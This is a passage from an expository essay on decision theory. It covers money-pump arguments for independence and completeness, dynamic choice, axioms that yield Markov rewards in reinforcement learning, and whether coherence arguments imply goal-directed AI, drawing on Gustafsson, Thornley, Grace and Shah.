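The table is easiest to read from the bottom. At the last offer, Omar might accept or refuse, because he has a gap between the violin and the telescope less £10. At the third, he takes the telescope to avoid the risk of paying £10 for it later. At the second, he might again accept or refuse. At the first, he pays £10 to keep his violin, since refusing could cost him £20 and can't get him anything he prefers. He could have kept the violin without paying by refusing all four offers.

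This pump needs three premises that Iris's doesn't. The first is that if a gap persists when one option is made slightly worse, it must also persist when the other is. The second is that an irrational sequence of choices must contain an irrational choice, unless the agent's beliefs or preferences are already at fault. The third is that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent later does. The argument uses decision-tree separability first to derive the rule of caution and then at the second and fourth offers, where it leaves Omar free to take the worse deal.

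### Remembering what one has turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in 2023 that an agent with gaps can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Omar can then refuse the trader's first offer safely. At the second, he won't keep the violin for £20, because he has just turned down keeping it for £10. At the third, he may take the telescope for free. If he doesn't, he won't pay £10 for it at the fourth, so he keeps the violin for free.

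The policy never makes Omar act against a preference if his strict preferences are transitive, he knows the tree, and he looks ahead. If it did, he would have turned down X to reach a choice between Y and Z, where the policy forbids Y because he prefers X to Y, even though he prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, he also prefers X to Z. Everything he could get by going on was therefore worse than X, so an agent who looks ahead would have taken X.

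Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, published the same year, develops the idea formally. Petersen distinguishes an agent that nobody can force into a sure loss from one that never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain. To secure the second, stronger property, Petersen proposes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, under which the agent chooses among whole plans instead of taking each step by itself.

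Such rules violate decision-tree separability. Suppose Omar has swapped his violin for the telescope, and the trader now offers the violin back for a £10 fee. The trader makes the same offer to Omar's neighbour, who has the same preferences and the same kind of telescope but never had a violin. The same outcomes are open to both of them, yet the policy allows the neighbour to accept and forbids Omar to, only because Omar could earlier have kept his violin for free.

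Gustafsson discusses a similar policy, under which an agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. He accepts that this policy would block his argument for completeness if rationality required it, but he doesn't see why departing from the plan would be irrational. If Omar planned not to pay £10 for the telescope, he did so because he could get it for free, and he no longer has that reason once the free offer is gone.

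That may be right about rationality, but it doesn't support a forecast about AI, which is only right if agents with gaps risk losing something. An agent that follows the policy doesn't, whether or not rationality requires it to follow the policy. Gustafsson's rule of caution is also hard to believe when an agent knows how it will break ties. If Omar is certain that he would keep the telescope, it is odd to call the first swap irrational because of a second swap he won't make. Gustafsson grants that the result may seem puzzling, but replies that his argument assumed nothing about what the agent expects.

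The policy restricts Omar more than it first appears to. Suppose that on Monday he can have a violin for £10 or a telescope for free, and on Tuesday a telescope for £10 or a violin for free. He has no preference between the options on either day. If he pays both times, he ends up with one of each and £20 less than if he had made the opposite choices. To avoid this, he must compare the total holdings that his choices across both days could give him. If he paid £10 for the violin on Monday, he can't pay £10 for the telescope on Tuesday.

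Over many such days, his choices would look more and more like those of someone with a settled exchange rate. Writers on incomplete preferences in AI call this trammelling. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that Petersen's rule moves all of the trammelling to the first step, when the agent settles on a plan, rather than removing it. Omar's choices on the two days give this objection some support. But his preferences didn't determine the rate he ends up with, because it depends on which option he happened to pick on Monday.

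### Three ways to go through a tree

Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) compares agents by how they deal with their own later choices. Iris could respond to the trader with the die in three ways.

| | First offer: pay $100 | Second offer: swap for $1 million | What she faces before the roll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | refuses | accepts | a 2/3 chance of $1 million |
| Sophisticated | pays | doesn't arise | a 1/3 chance of $3 million, less $100 |
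| Resolute | refuses | refuses | a 1/3 chance of $3 million |

A myopic chooser treats each offer as the only one she will get. This trader earns nothing from her, but another could. He would start her with a 2/3 chance of $1 million and, before the roll, charge her $100 to exchange it for the 1/3 chance of $3 million. If the die showed 1, 2, 3 or 4, he would charge her another $100 to exchange the coin flip for a sure $1 million. She would end up with what her original gamble would have given her, less $200, or less $100 if the die showed 5 or 6. This pump works only because she doesn't look ahead.

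A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will do later and takes it as given, as Iris did when she paid. A resolute chooser picks the best plan for the whole decision tree and follows it. If Iris is resolute and the die shows 1 to 4, she keeps the coin flip, though she would take the $1 million if someone offered her the same choice with no earlier choices or die roll.

Each way of choosing violates a different part of Hammond's assumptions. Myopic Iris abandons the course she liked best at the start, which violates dynamic consistency. Sophisticated Iris carries out her plan, but her plan depends on the shape of the tree. She pays for a ticket that she would have kept for free if there had been no second offer. Resolute Iris violates decision-tree separability.

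The economist Mark Machina defended agents of the last kind in 1989 with a version of Diamond's example. A mother tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat, and Abigail wins. If only the open options mattered, the mother would face the same choice as before the toss and would want to toss again. Clearly she should give Abigail the treat. Gustafsson gives the same answer that defenders of independence give to Diamond. A treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from a treat without one, so the mother is responding to what she can still bring about. This answer accounts for fairness, but it also means Machina's example doesn't help Iris. Gustafsson would not allow her to count $1 million after a lucky roll as a different outcome from $1 million without one.

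What, then, keeps resolute Iris to her plan when she could swap? Gustafsson goes through the possible answers and rejects them all.

- She acts against her present preference. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because her preference already takes in everything she cares about. She might reply that the plan has served her well. But at the second offer the alternative to following it is no longer the poor prospect she faced without a plan. It is $1 million, which she likes better.
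- Adopting the plan changes her preferences. Then, says Gustafsson, the pump has made its point, because she had to give up her old preferences to escape it.
- Adopting the plan makes her unable to depart from it. In that case she has an extra option that the original tree didn't contain, like Odysseus having himself tied to the mast. The trader can put a price on that option high enough to deter her.
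- She cares about keeping to plans, or about not being pumped. Gustafsson finds it irrational to care about either for its own sake, since whatever she gave up earlier is a sunk cost.

These are good objections to resoluteness as an ideal of rationality, though the last depends on a judgement about what one may care about. They are weaker as grounds for predicting behaviour. If Iris changes her preference only for the length of one plan, she will still choose the $1 million outright tomorrow and the 1/3 chance of $3 million the day after. Her choices over lotteries will keep violating independence without losing her anything. Gustafsson appeals to what planning feels like to argue that we can depart from our plans, and we do feel free to change our minds. But a program that computes a plan once and then executes it may have no step at which it reconsiders, in which case it needs no outside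 constraint to keep it to the plan.

*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that an agent who knows about a pump would refuse the trade, even if it preferred to accept at that moment, and that decision-tree separability rules this out. The objection is fair, but the title overstates it. Under separability, agents can remember everything and use what they remember to predict what will happen next. The principle only rules out treating a lost option as itself a reason for a choice.

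### The dispute of March 2026

In March 2026, a post on LessWrong compared independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which geometers tried to prove for two thousand years before finding consistent geometries without it. The post argued that Hammond's theorem shows independence is sufficient for avoiding exploitation, but not that it is necessary. An agent can give up consequentialism, keep dynamic consistency, and still avoid exploitation. The post originally claimed that both resolute and sophisticated choosers are immune to money pumps.

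Thornley pointed out that half of this is wrong. On the usual definition, an agent is pumped if it knows the whole set-up and still pays for something it could have kept for free. Sophisticated Iris does this when she pays $100 for her own ticket. The post's author accepted the correction and added notes saying that only the resolute chooser is immune. Agents can still violate independence safely if they are willing to let closed branches of the tree affect their choices, but this is a narrower claim than the original one.

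The post also proposed that a rational agent maximizes the long-run growth rate of its wealth, and presented this as a case of resolute choice that violates independence. Commenters objected that when gains and losses compound, maximizing growth is the same as maximizing the expected logarithm of final wealth, which is the ordinary expected utility Mia used to price her bets on a coin. Her ranking of lotteries over final wealth stays the same even when a change in the environment changes which bet is best, so she doesn't violate independence. An expected utility maximizer like this also sticks to its plans because it never wants to depart from them.

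The post made a similar mistake when it counted updateless decision theory as further evidence against independence. On this theory, a proposal from AI safety research, an agent chooses a single policy covering every situation it might meet and doesn't reconsider when it learns which situation it is in. Such an agent can rank whole policies by their expected utility, and then it satisfies independence over policies. Rejecting decision-tree separability removes one argument for independence, but it doesn't require an agent to violate independence.

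### Does the argument assume what it sets out to prove?

Under independence, what Iris would get on a 5 or 6 shouldn't affect how she ranks the things she could get on 1 to 4. Under decision-tree separability, once the die has shown 1 to 4, what she would have got on a 5 or 6 shouldn't affect what she chooses. For any group of states, there is a tree in which the agent first learns that the true state is in that group, so every case of independence over states has a matching case of separability over a tree. If an agent's plans and choices always agree, the two principles are equivalent. A critic can therefore say that Gustafsson's money pump assumes the separability it is meant to establish.

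Gustafsson's side can answer that independence applies before the roll and separability after it, and that this difference matters. Before the roll, both branches are possible, and someone who agrees with Buchak or Allais can say that a prospect's parts complement each other, so that a risk of getting nothing in one part changes how much a risk in another matters. After the roll, one of those parts is gone. The only uncertainty left is the coin flip, which Iris has already said she would give up for $1 million. So her reason for rejecting independence doesn't carry over to separability. Ordinary cases also support separability; for example, having paid for a ticket is no reason to sit through a dull film. It is not a fallacy to argue from separability, which people accept, to independence, which they dispute.

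The critics' best reply is that the pump relies on two different standards for Iris's choices, and that neither standard supports both steps of the argument. *Money-Pump Arguments* reports a version of this reply from the philosopher Johanna Thoma. The prediction that Iris will swap assumes that she does best by choosing whatever she most prefers at the time. The criticism of her for paying $100 rests on a comparison with a plan that was open at the start, so it assumes that she does best by her preferences over whole plans.

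Gustafsson responds by asking why one shouldn't accept both. They never conflict for an expected utility maximizer, and if Iris is bound to violate one of them, that counts against her preferences. But this argument works only against someone who already accepts both. A resolute agent judges herself by the plans open to her at the start, and she meets that standard. A sophisticated agent who judges each choice by what she could actually bring about has no reason to regret the $100, because she got the option she preferred given what she would have done later.

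So the argument isn't circular, but avoiding waste isn't enough to imply independence. If Iris is resolute, she keeps both her ticket and her $100, and if Omar follows his policy, he keeps his violin. These pumps give us reason to predict that an advanced AI would satisfy independence or completeness only if we already expect it to decide afresh at every point, considering only the options still open.

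There is some reason to expect the opposite. In an example from Derek Parfit, a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and will take her to town for $100, payable on arrival. The driver is an excellent judge of whether people will pay. Once in town, a selfish traveller who considers only the options still open would keep her money, so the driver leaves her behind, even if she satisfies every axiom of expected utility. A resolute traveller, who keeps to her plans, would pay, so the driver takes her to town and she survives. An agent capable enough to foresee such situations would have a reason to make itself resolute, and Iris's pump doesn't work on resolute agents.

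## Does coherence imply that value adds up over time?

Coherence does not imply that value adds up over time. An agent that wants some variety can satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and so maximize expected utility, even though no set of rewards for single moments adds up to its utility for a whole history.

### An agent that wants variety

Ivo does either archery (A) or badminton (B) each evening on Monday and Tuesday. He only wants a change on the second evening, so AB and BA are each worth 1 to him, and AA and BB are each worth 0. He ranks lotteries over these sequences by their expected utility, so a coin flip between AB and AA is worth ½.

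Suppose his utility were the sum of a reward m for Monday's activity and a reward t for Tuesday's. These can be two different functions, which already allows for any discount on Tuesday. Then:

- m(A) + t(B) = 1
- m(B) + t(A) = 1
- m(A) + t(A) = 0
- m(B) + t(B) = 0

The left sides of the first two equations add up to m(A) + m(B) + t(A) + t(B), and so do the left sides of the last two. This total would have to be both 2 and 0.

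Choosing other numbers for the four sequences doesn't help. Ivo prefers AB to AA, which requires t(B) > t(A), and he prefers BA to BB, which requires t(A) > t(B). Both can't hold, so no sum reproduces even his ranking. His preferences violate the simplest form of coordinate independence, with evenings as the coordinates.

Ivo ranks whole sequences consistently, so a trader can't exploit him, as with Tom's bread and cheese. Someone who recorded only his Tuesdays might still think his preferences were circular, because on some Tuesdays he would pay to swap archery for badminton and on others to do the opposite.

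Ivo also satisfies decision-tree separability, which requires him to ignore options he can no longer reach but allows him to consider what has already happened. After archery on Monday, the only sequences he can still bring about are AA and AB, and he prefers AB. He would choose badminton on Tuesday even if archery had been his only option on Monday.

### Axioms that produce rewards

Additivity over time is a standard assumption in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from a numerical reward. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed the "reward hypothesis" that we can think of all goals as maximizing the expected total of some reward. Several theorists have since worked out which conditions an agent's preferences must meet for this to be true.

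Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms to lotteries over histories. A history is a chain of steps, each made up of a state, an action and the state that results. They then add one of three further axioms, each stronger than the one above it in this table:

| Added axiom | Utility of a history |
|---|---|
| None | One number for the whole history |
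| Memorylessness | Each step has a reward, and a positive multiplier on the value of everything after it |
| Additivity | The sum of the steps' rewards |
| Path-obliviousness | The value of the last state minus the value of the first |

Path-obliviousness suits chess, where only the result matters, but not figure skating.

Memorylessness requires that if two possible futures start from the same state, adding the same past before both never changes which one the agent prefers. Ivo violates this if Tuesday's state doesn't record what he did on Monday. Because the multipliers are positive, they can't represent his preferences. Preferring AB to AA would still require a final evening of badminton to be worth more than one of archery, and preferring BA to BB would require the opposite.

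Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh consider memorylessness reasonable when the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the future. They suggest that it should then also contain everything relevant to comparing futures. But predicting the future and valuing it can require different information. Ivo can go to either club on Tuesday whatever he did on Monday, but what he did on Monday affects which one he wants to go to.

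The additivity axiom is more complicated. Let g and h be two pasts that end in the same state, let L and M be lotteries over futures from that state, and let N and K be any other lotteries. For every probability p, the axiom requires that

p(g then L) + (1 − p)N ≽ p(g then M) + (1 − p)K

if and only if the same holds with h in place of g. When N and K are the same, lottery independence removes them, and what is left is essentially memorylessness. When they differ, the comparison also depends on how large the gap between L and M is. So the past may not change the size of that gap, whereas under memorylessness it only may not reverse it.

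This stronger requirement rules out ordinary impatience. Suppose a treat is worth 10, an uneventful day is worth 0, and an agent is indifferent between getting the treat if a fair coin lands heads and getting it if the coin lands tails. By additivity, the agent must stay indifferent if, in both gambles, an uneventful day comes first whenever the coin lands heads. That day delays the treat only in the first gamble, so an agent that multiplies the value of anything a day away by 0.9 values the first gamble at 4.5 and the second at 5. Only a multiplier of 1 makes them equal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh bring discounting back by treating it as a chance that everything ends after each step.

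Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, build discounting into the axiom itself. Their condition, temporal γ-indifference, assigns each step t a number γ(t) from 0 to 1. For all lotteries F and G over histories, the agent must be indifferent between these two:

- t then F with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise G
- t then G with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise F

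Putting t in front of F and G multiplies the difference between their utilities by γ(t). The probabilities express this without using utility. If F is the treat, G is nothing, t is the uneventful day and γ(t) is 0.9, the probabilities are 10/19 and 9/19, and both lotteries are worth 90/19.

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences over lotteries of finite histories satisfy this condition and the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if and only if the expectation of some utility function u ranks the lotteries, where the empty history has utility 0 and

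u(t then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h).

The reward r(t) is "Markov" because it depends only on the step t. A history of three steps is worth r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃). Bowling and colleagues also show that their condition is equivalent to additivity if γ is fixed at 1 for every step, and to memorylessness if γ is allowed to exceed 1.

The agent's preferences determine the discounts, and they determine the rewards except for their unit. So discounting is part of what the agent wants. According to *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), many reinforcement learning systems use a discount mainly to make training stable, but an engineer who picks 0.99 for that reason has also chosen how much weight the system gives to future rewards. The axioms don't require a constant rate. The move that ends a game can have a γ of 0, so that nothing after it counts. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement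 Learning* (Pitis, 2019) had earlier derived a discount that depends on the state and the action, and that can exceed 1 as long as the agent discounts in the long run.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* whether a designer can always find a Markov reward for the behaviour she wants. They found that some tasks have no such reward, and gave efficient procedures for finding one when it exists. In one of their examples, there are two states and two actions, and the designer accepts any policy that takes different actions in the two states. Bowling and colleagues show that this violates temporal γ-indifference. Whether an action is acceptable in one state depends on what the agent does in the other, just as the better activity for Ivo on Tuesday depends on Monday's.

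In another example, the designer accepts one policy and rejects a second that differs only in how it acts in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases from the start because both policies produce the same histories.

### Objectives with different time preferences

A single agent may have several objectives, or serve several people, who discount the future at different rates. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates the difficulty with an agent that either works or plays each day. A day of play is worth 0.5 if it is today, and half as much for each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3 if it is today, and loses a tenth of its value for each day of delay. The agent adds the two objectives together:

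| Plan | Value of play | Value of work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent will face the same table and play again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan on the list.

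Pitis proves that this difficulty is general. Suppose each objective and the combined ranking satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency, which here means that tomorrow's ranking of plans agrees with today's. Suppose also that the combined ranking ranks two plans equally whenever every objective does, and that every objective affects the combined ranking. Then all the objectives must have the same discount factors. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the combined value must be a weighted sum of the objectives' values, with fixed weights, but dynamic consistency requires each objective's weight to shrink at that objective's own rate.

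Letting the weights depend on the past solves this problem. After one day, play gets a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Playing on the second day and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, while working straight away is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70. The agent now carries out its plan, but its reward for a day of play is no longer Markov, because it depends on what happened on earlier days.

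This is a milder failure than Ivo's. The agent's total is still a sum with one term for each day, and the agent needs to know only how many days have passed. If the discounts depend on what the agent does, as Pitis allows, the agent has to remember more about the past, though one running number per objective is enough. Ivo's preferences can't be represented as the sum of a term for Monday and a term for Tuesday, even if the two terms are different functions.

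After ten days, the weight on play is about 0.001 and the weight on work is about 0.35, so a consistent agent that started out caring about both will never play again. Pitis objects that this consistency gives the first day's preferences control over all later days, and suggests letting their influence fade.

Different discount rates are one source of trouble. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also finds limits for tasks that involve attitudes to risk and for "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

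### Putting the past into the state

Ivo's utility becomes a sum again if Tuesday's state records what he did on Monday. He then gets a reward of 1 for badminton in the state "archery last time", 1 for archery in the state "badminton last time", and 0 otherwise. AB is worth 0 + 1, and AA is worth 0 + 0.

The same method works for any utility function over histories and requires no axioms beyond von Neumann and Morgenstern's. As Bowling and colleagues point out, one can define the reward for taking step t after history h as u(h then t) − u(h), the change in utility from adding that step. When these rewards are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the whole history.

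The preferences determine how much of the past the state must contain. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, derives the smallest memory that lets an agent with dynamically consistent preferences evaluate its plans one step at a time. This memory can merge two pasts if they lead to the same physical state, the agent is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and they remain equivalent after any further step they share.

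Suppose someone can choose from ten activities each day and wants to try as many different ones as possible in a week. There are ten million possible weeks, but she only has to remember which activities she has tried, and there are 1,024 possible sets of those. If her preferences depend on a habit, she may only need to track a single number that rises and falls with past consumption. If her preferences allow no such summary, she has to remember more and more as the history gets longer.

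Haskell's result doesn't by itself imply that value adds up over time. The agent computes the value of a plan from today's consumption and the value of what follows, but the formula that combines them need not be a sum.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* describes enlarging the state as the main way researchers restore consistency and keep such problems tractable. This works well for computing what to do, but using it to defend the claim that coherent agents maximize a sum of rewards removes most of the claim's content. If a reward for archery depends only on the day of the week, then Ivo's choice this Tuesday is evidence about his choice next Tuesday. But if the reward depends on everything that has ever happened to him, each reward applies to a situation that never recurs, so his past choices place no limits on his future ones.

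The additivity axiom loses its content in the same way. It applies only when different pasts lead to the same state. If the state records the entire past and the agent always starts from the same place, this never happens, so the axiom excludes nothing. Similarly, redescribing outcomes protected lottery independence from Allais's example but made that axiom exclude less.

A claim that an agent's rewards depend on only a small memory of the past is testable. Ivo could refute the claim that only his last activity matters to him by refusing to return to archery after a single evening of badminton. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, add that a ranking doesn't determine a reward function until we also decide how rewards combine. A claim that an agent maximizes reward is therefore informative only if it specifies what the rewards may depend on and how they combine.

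### Respecting improvements at each time and in each state

Some theorems derive a sum over time from premises that don't mention addition and look hard to reject. Li, Rohde and Wakker (2026), in *The Deceptive Beauty of Monotonicity, and the Million-Dollar Question*, consider tables of payments with a row for each state of the world and a column for each date. Their premises are:

- The ranking of tables is complete, transitive and continuous.
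- Raising any single payment makes the table better.
- Stream monotonicity: replacing the payments in one state with a stream the agent prefers makes the table better.
- Act monotonicity: replacing the payments at one date with a gamble the agent prefers makes the table better.

Li and colleagues prove that an agent satisfies all of these if and only if it maximizes discounted expected utility. That is, there are probabilities pᵢ, positive discount factors dⱼ and a single utility function U such that the agent ranks tables by the sum of pᵢ × dⱼ × U(xᵢⱼ) over all cells, where xᵢⱼ is the payment in state i at date j.

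André Nataf published the underlying mathematics in 1948, and Gorman's theorem on overlapping groups of coordinates explains it. Stream monotonicity makes every row separable, and act monotonicity makes every column separable. Because each row overlaps each column in one cell, the ranking must be representable as a sum of terms, one for each cell. These terms are proportional to each other because the agent ranks streams the same way in every state and gambles the same way at every date.

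Mongin and Pivato (2015), in *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, prove a more general version that doesn't require every combination of payments to be available. They apply it to consumption, with goods in place of states. Suppose an agent ranks baskets at each date and streams of each good, and its overall ranking rises whenever one of these baskets or streams is replaced by a better one. If the overall ranking is also continuous and more of any good is always better, the agent's utility must be a sum with one term for each good at each date. With further assumptions, including impatience and a ranking of plans that stays the same when every plan is shifted by one date, the terms shrink by a constant factor from each date to the next.

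This conclusion rules out left and right shoes being worth more together than apart, and it rules out habits, in which today's consumption changes the value of tomorrow's. Mongin and Pivato mention habits as an objection and expect many readers to reject the premises because of what they imply.

An agent that values variety or has habits must reject separability across dates, which is act monotonicity in Li and colleagues' theorem. For Ivo, which activity is better on Tuesday depends on what he did on Monday. A coffee drinker may want today's cup more after a week of coffee than after a week without it. Both can still accept stream monotonicity, because their ranking of whole weeks doesn't depend on the state of the world.

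Even an agent that ranks riskless streams by their sum may have to reject act monotonicity. Rosa can move money freely between this year and next, and her utility is the square root of her total payments. This year she has a ticket that pays £100 if a coin lands heads. For next year she can choose a ticket that pays £100 on heads or one that pays £100 on tails, decided by the same toss. Each gives her an even chance of £100, so taken alone they are equally good. But with the tails ticket she gets £100 for certain, for an expected utility of √100 = 10. With the heads ticket she gets £200 or nothing, for an expected utility of ½ × √200, or about 7.1. If this year's ticket paid on tails, she would want the heads ticket for next year instead. Li, Rohde and Wakker note in the 2024 version of their paper that dates interact whenever an agent maximizes the expectation of a utility function over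 streams that is not a sum.

One might hope to drop expected utility and keep the dates separable. Li and colleagues show that this fails if the agent simply adds up the payments in each state and then gives extra weight to the worst state. Take a rank-dependent agent who counts the lower total in full and a quarter of the improvement to the higher one. He must choose whether this year's £1 comes on heads or on tails:

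| Next year's payment | This year's £1 on heads | This year's £1 on tails |
|---|---|---|
| £2 on tails | Totals of £1 and £2, value 1.25 | Totals of £0 and £3, value 0.75 |
| £2 on heads | Totals of £3 and £0, value 0.75 | Totals of £2 and £1, value 1.25 |

His choice for this year depends on next year's payment, even though his formula adds up the years. This is unavoidable because, according to the theorem, an agent who meets the other premises but whose preferences are not a sum must violate act monotonicity or stream monotonicity. Li and colleagues regard separability as most plausible for risk, for the reason that persuaded Samuelson, and least plausible for time. By their ordering, then, act monotonicity is usually the premise to give up.

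Following act monotonicity can leave an agent worse off by her own preferences, because it requires her to accept improvements as judged by her ranking of gambles taken alone. Suppose Rosa's heads ticket for next year paid £101 instead of £100. Taken alone, it would then be better than the tails ticket, so act monotonicity would require her to choose it. She would be giving up a certain £100 for an even chance of £201 or nothing, which is worth about 7.1 to her instead of 10.

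## Does goal-directed behaviour follow from coherence?

Coherence alone does not make an agent goal-directed. It restricts behaviour only if something limits what the agent can care about. The most important limit is that the agent must treat two routes to the same result as equally good.

*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes a goal-directed system as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. In Grace's reconstruction, the argument from coherence to dangerous AI starts from the claim that agents do best by giving consistent numbers to the things they care about and maximizing the expected sum. It ends with the claim that highly intelligent agents with goals are dangerous because their goals may differ from ours.

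The sum in the starting claim is an assumption beyond coherence. Ivo wants a different activity each evening. His preferences are coherent, but no sum of rewards for single evenings represents them. As Grace says, rationality doesn't require anyone to care about the small units that make up a larger situation. An airline hasn't money-pumped a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, if she wanted the whole trip.

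### Any behaviour maximizes something

Rohin Shah claimed that the argument would fail even without the sum, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot might lie on the floor and twitch according to a long, pointless list. We can define a utility function that, after every possible history, assigns 1 to the action the robot would take and 0 to every other action. The robot then gets 1 at every step, which is the maximum. The same construction works for an agent that always picks the option labelled "A".

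The trick needs a small change when actions affect how long the process lasts. Suppose the list tells the robot to twitch once and then switch itself off, which earns 2 points. If it stayed on instead, it would lose the second point but could earn ten more later. The utility function must therefore give no points after the robot first departs from the list.

This utility function is already a sum over moments, with rewards that depend on the entire past, so additivity over time would not exclude the robot.

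The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't rule out the twitching robot either. Most of them concern lotteries, and Shah asks us to imagine a world without chance, where an AI can predict everything perfectly. This AI would be no less dangerous than one that has to guess. But without lotteries, the axioms require little more than a transitive ranking of outcomes, and it seems unlikely that transitivity could cause an AI to take over the world.

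Shah makes a similar point about the worry that a slightly wrong utility function would lead to catastrophe. If a utility function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, a slight error might do no more than give 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe. The worry is reasonable when the error concerns a goal, such as what makes human lives go well, but then we have already assumed that the system has a goal.

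Shah was not arguing that advanced AI will be harmless. He thinks people may well build goal-directed systems, but that is a prediction about people and their methods, and no theorem about preferences implies it. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls Shah's argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

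### Grace's reply

Grace suggests that coherence may make some behaviour much more likely even if it rules none out. She adds that a system can look coherent from outside without being coherent, because coherence also depends on the preferences and beliefs that produce the behaviour.

Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership. It agrees to $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for extra morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 for evenings only, when it could have had the basic membership for $5. An observer could explain this by supposing that the program likes agreeing to things. But if it wants its user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next, it is wasting something it wants and has a reason to change.

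Pressure towards coherence may lead a system to reform itself, lead its makers to reform it, or let more coherent competitors displace it. Grace expects a reformed system to end up close to where it started. A creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will more likely settle on twelve than come to value one exact sequence of trades, or something unrelated. It will then waste less and so pursue its original goals more forcefully.

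She qualifies her claim about the strength of this force. It hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and people still choose as Allais predicted. It also doesn't act on a creature without anything like preferences, or correct every odd preference. A creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days is coherent, so it has no reason of its own to change. But its owner might have a reason to change it, if the owner would never trade thirteen blue balls for a red one.

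Coherence does not require the creature to settle on a price of twelve, or to value every red ball equally. If its range of acceptable prices is a gap in its preferences, it can avoid losses the way Omar did with his violin, by never taking anything worse than what it has already turned down. If it does settle on a price, that price can fall as it collects more red balls.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that nobody has explained what it means for a real system to have the inner preferences that Grace relies on. She counts a tendency to favour some outcomes across many circumstances as a preference, but that tendency is also behaviour. Ngo compared utility to the "health points" of characters in computer games. Health points are related to health, and one could prove theorems about them, but a doctor could not design an artificial liver by trying to maximize its health points. Another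 commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that a theory of health points would still be a great advance if it told doctors which patients to treat first.

Grace answers such doubts by comparing two parked cars. In one, a couple is happily sitting and talking. In the other, one partner wants to go to the mountains and the other to the sea, and neither will give way. We would expect only the second car to drive off once the couple resolves the quarrel. This makes it plausible that hidden conflict is real and affects later behaviour, but it doesn't tell us how to detect such conflict inside a neural network.

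Shah and Grace disagreed less than their titles suggest. Shah accepted that coherence could turn an agent with weak goals into one with strong goals, and had meant to deny only that intelligence by itself gives an agent goals. Grace had already taken coherence arguments to be about the change from weak goals to strong ones. AI Impacts writes in its summary that there is some pressure towards goal-directedness "given some minimal initial level" of it.

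### When only the end counts

Another way to give coherence content is to restrict what the utility function can depend on. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, do this for a simple deterministic process. At each time step, the agent sees the whole state and acts, and the state and action together determine the next state. Utility depends only on the final state. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state at each time.

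According to the theorem, some policies are optimal only if all final states have the same value. These are exactly the policies whose revealed preferences form cycles that connect all the final states.

Suppose a robot can enter a building by the front door or the side door, and can reach Room A or Room B from either. It goes to Room A if it came in at the front and to Room B if it came in at the side. The proof goes as follows:

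1. Work back from the end, giving each earlier state the value of the best final state the agent can still reach from it. In symbols, V(S, t) is the highest V(S′, t + 1) among the states S′ that the agent can reach next.
2. An optimal policy always moves to a next state with the highest value. So if it ends in one final state when it could have ended in another, the state it ends in is worth at least as much.
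3. The robot's choice at the front door therefore makes Room A worth at least as much as Room B, and its choice at the side door makes Room B worth at least as much as Room A. They must have equal value.
4. If circles like this connect all the final states, every final state has the same value. If they don't, put the states that circles do connect into groups, and number the groups so that one the policy chooses over another gets the higher number. The policy is optimal for those numbers.

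Longer circles have the same effect. *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, a companion post, describes a system that swaps the food it starts with, trading a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, or a pizza for a cookie. All three foods must then be equally valuable to it as final outcomes.

The proof doesn't involve anyone offering trades or collecting fees, so it doesn't matter whether anyone would bother to exploit the agent. The result also extends to nearly optimal agents. If such an agent chooses inconsistently between two final states, their values can differ only slightly. However, the proof requires the agent to see the whole state, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that it fails when the agent is uncertain about the state.

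The theorem rules out little, but more than Shah's construction, which ruled out nothing. A policy could cycle among 999 of 1,000 final states and still maximize some utility function, as long as it avoided the remaining state whenever it could.

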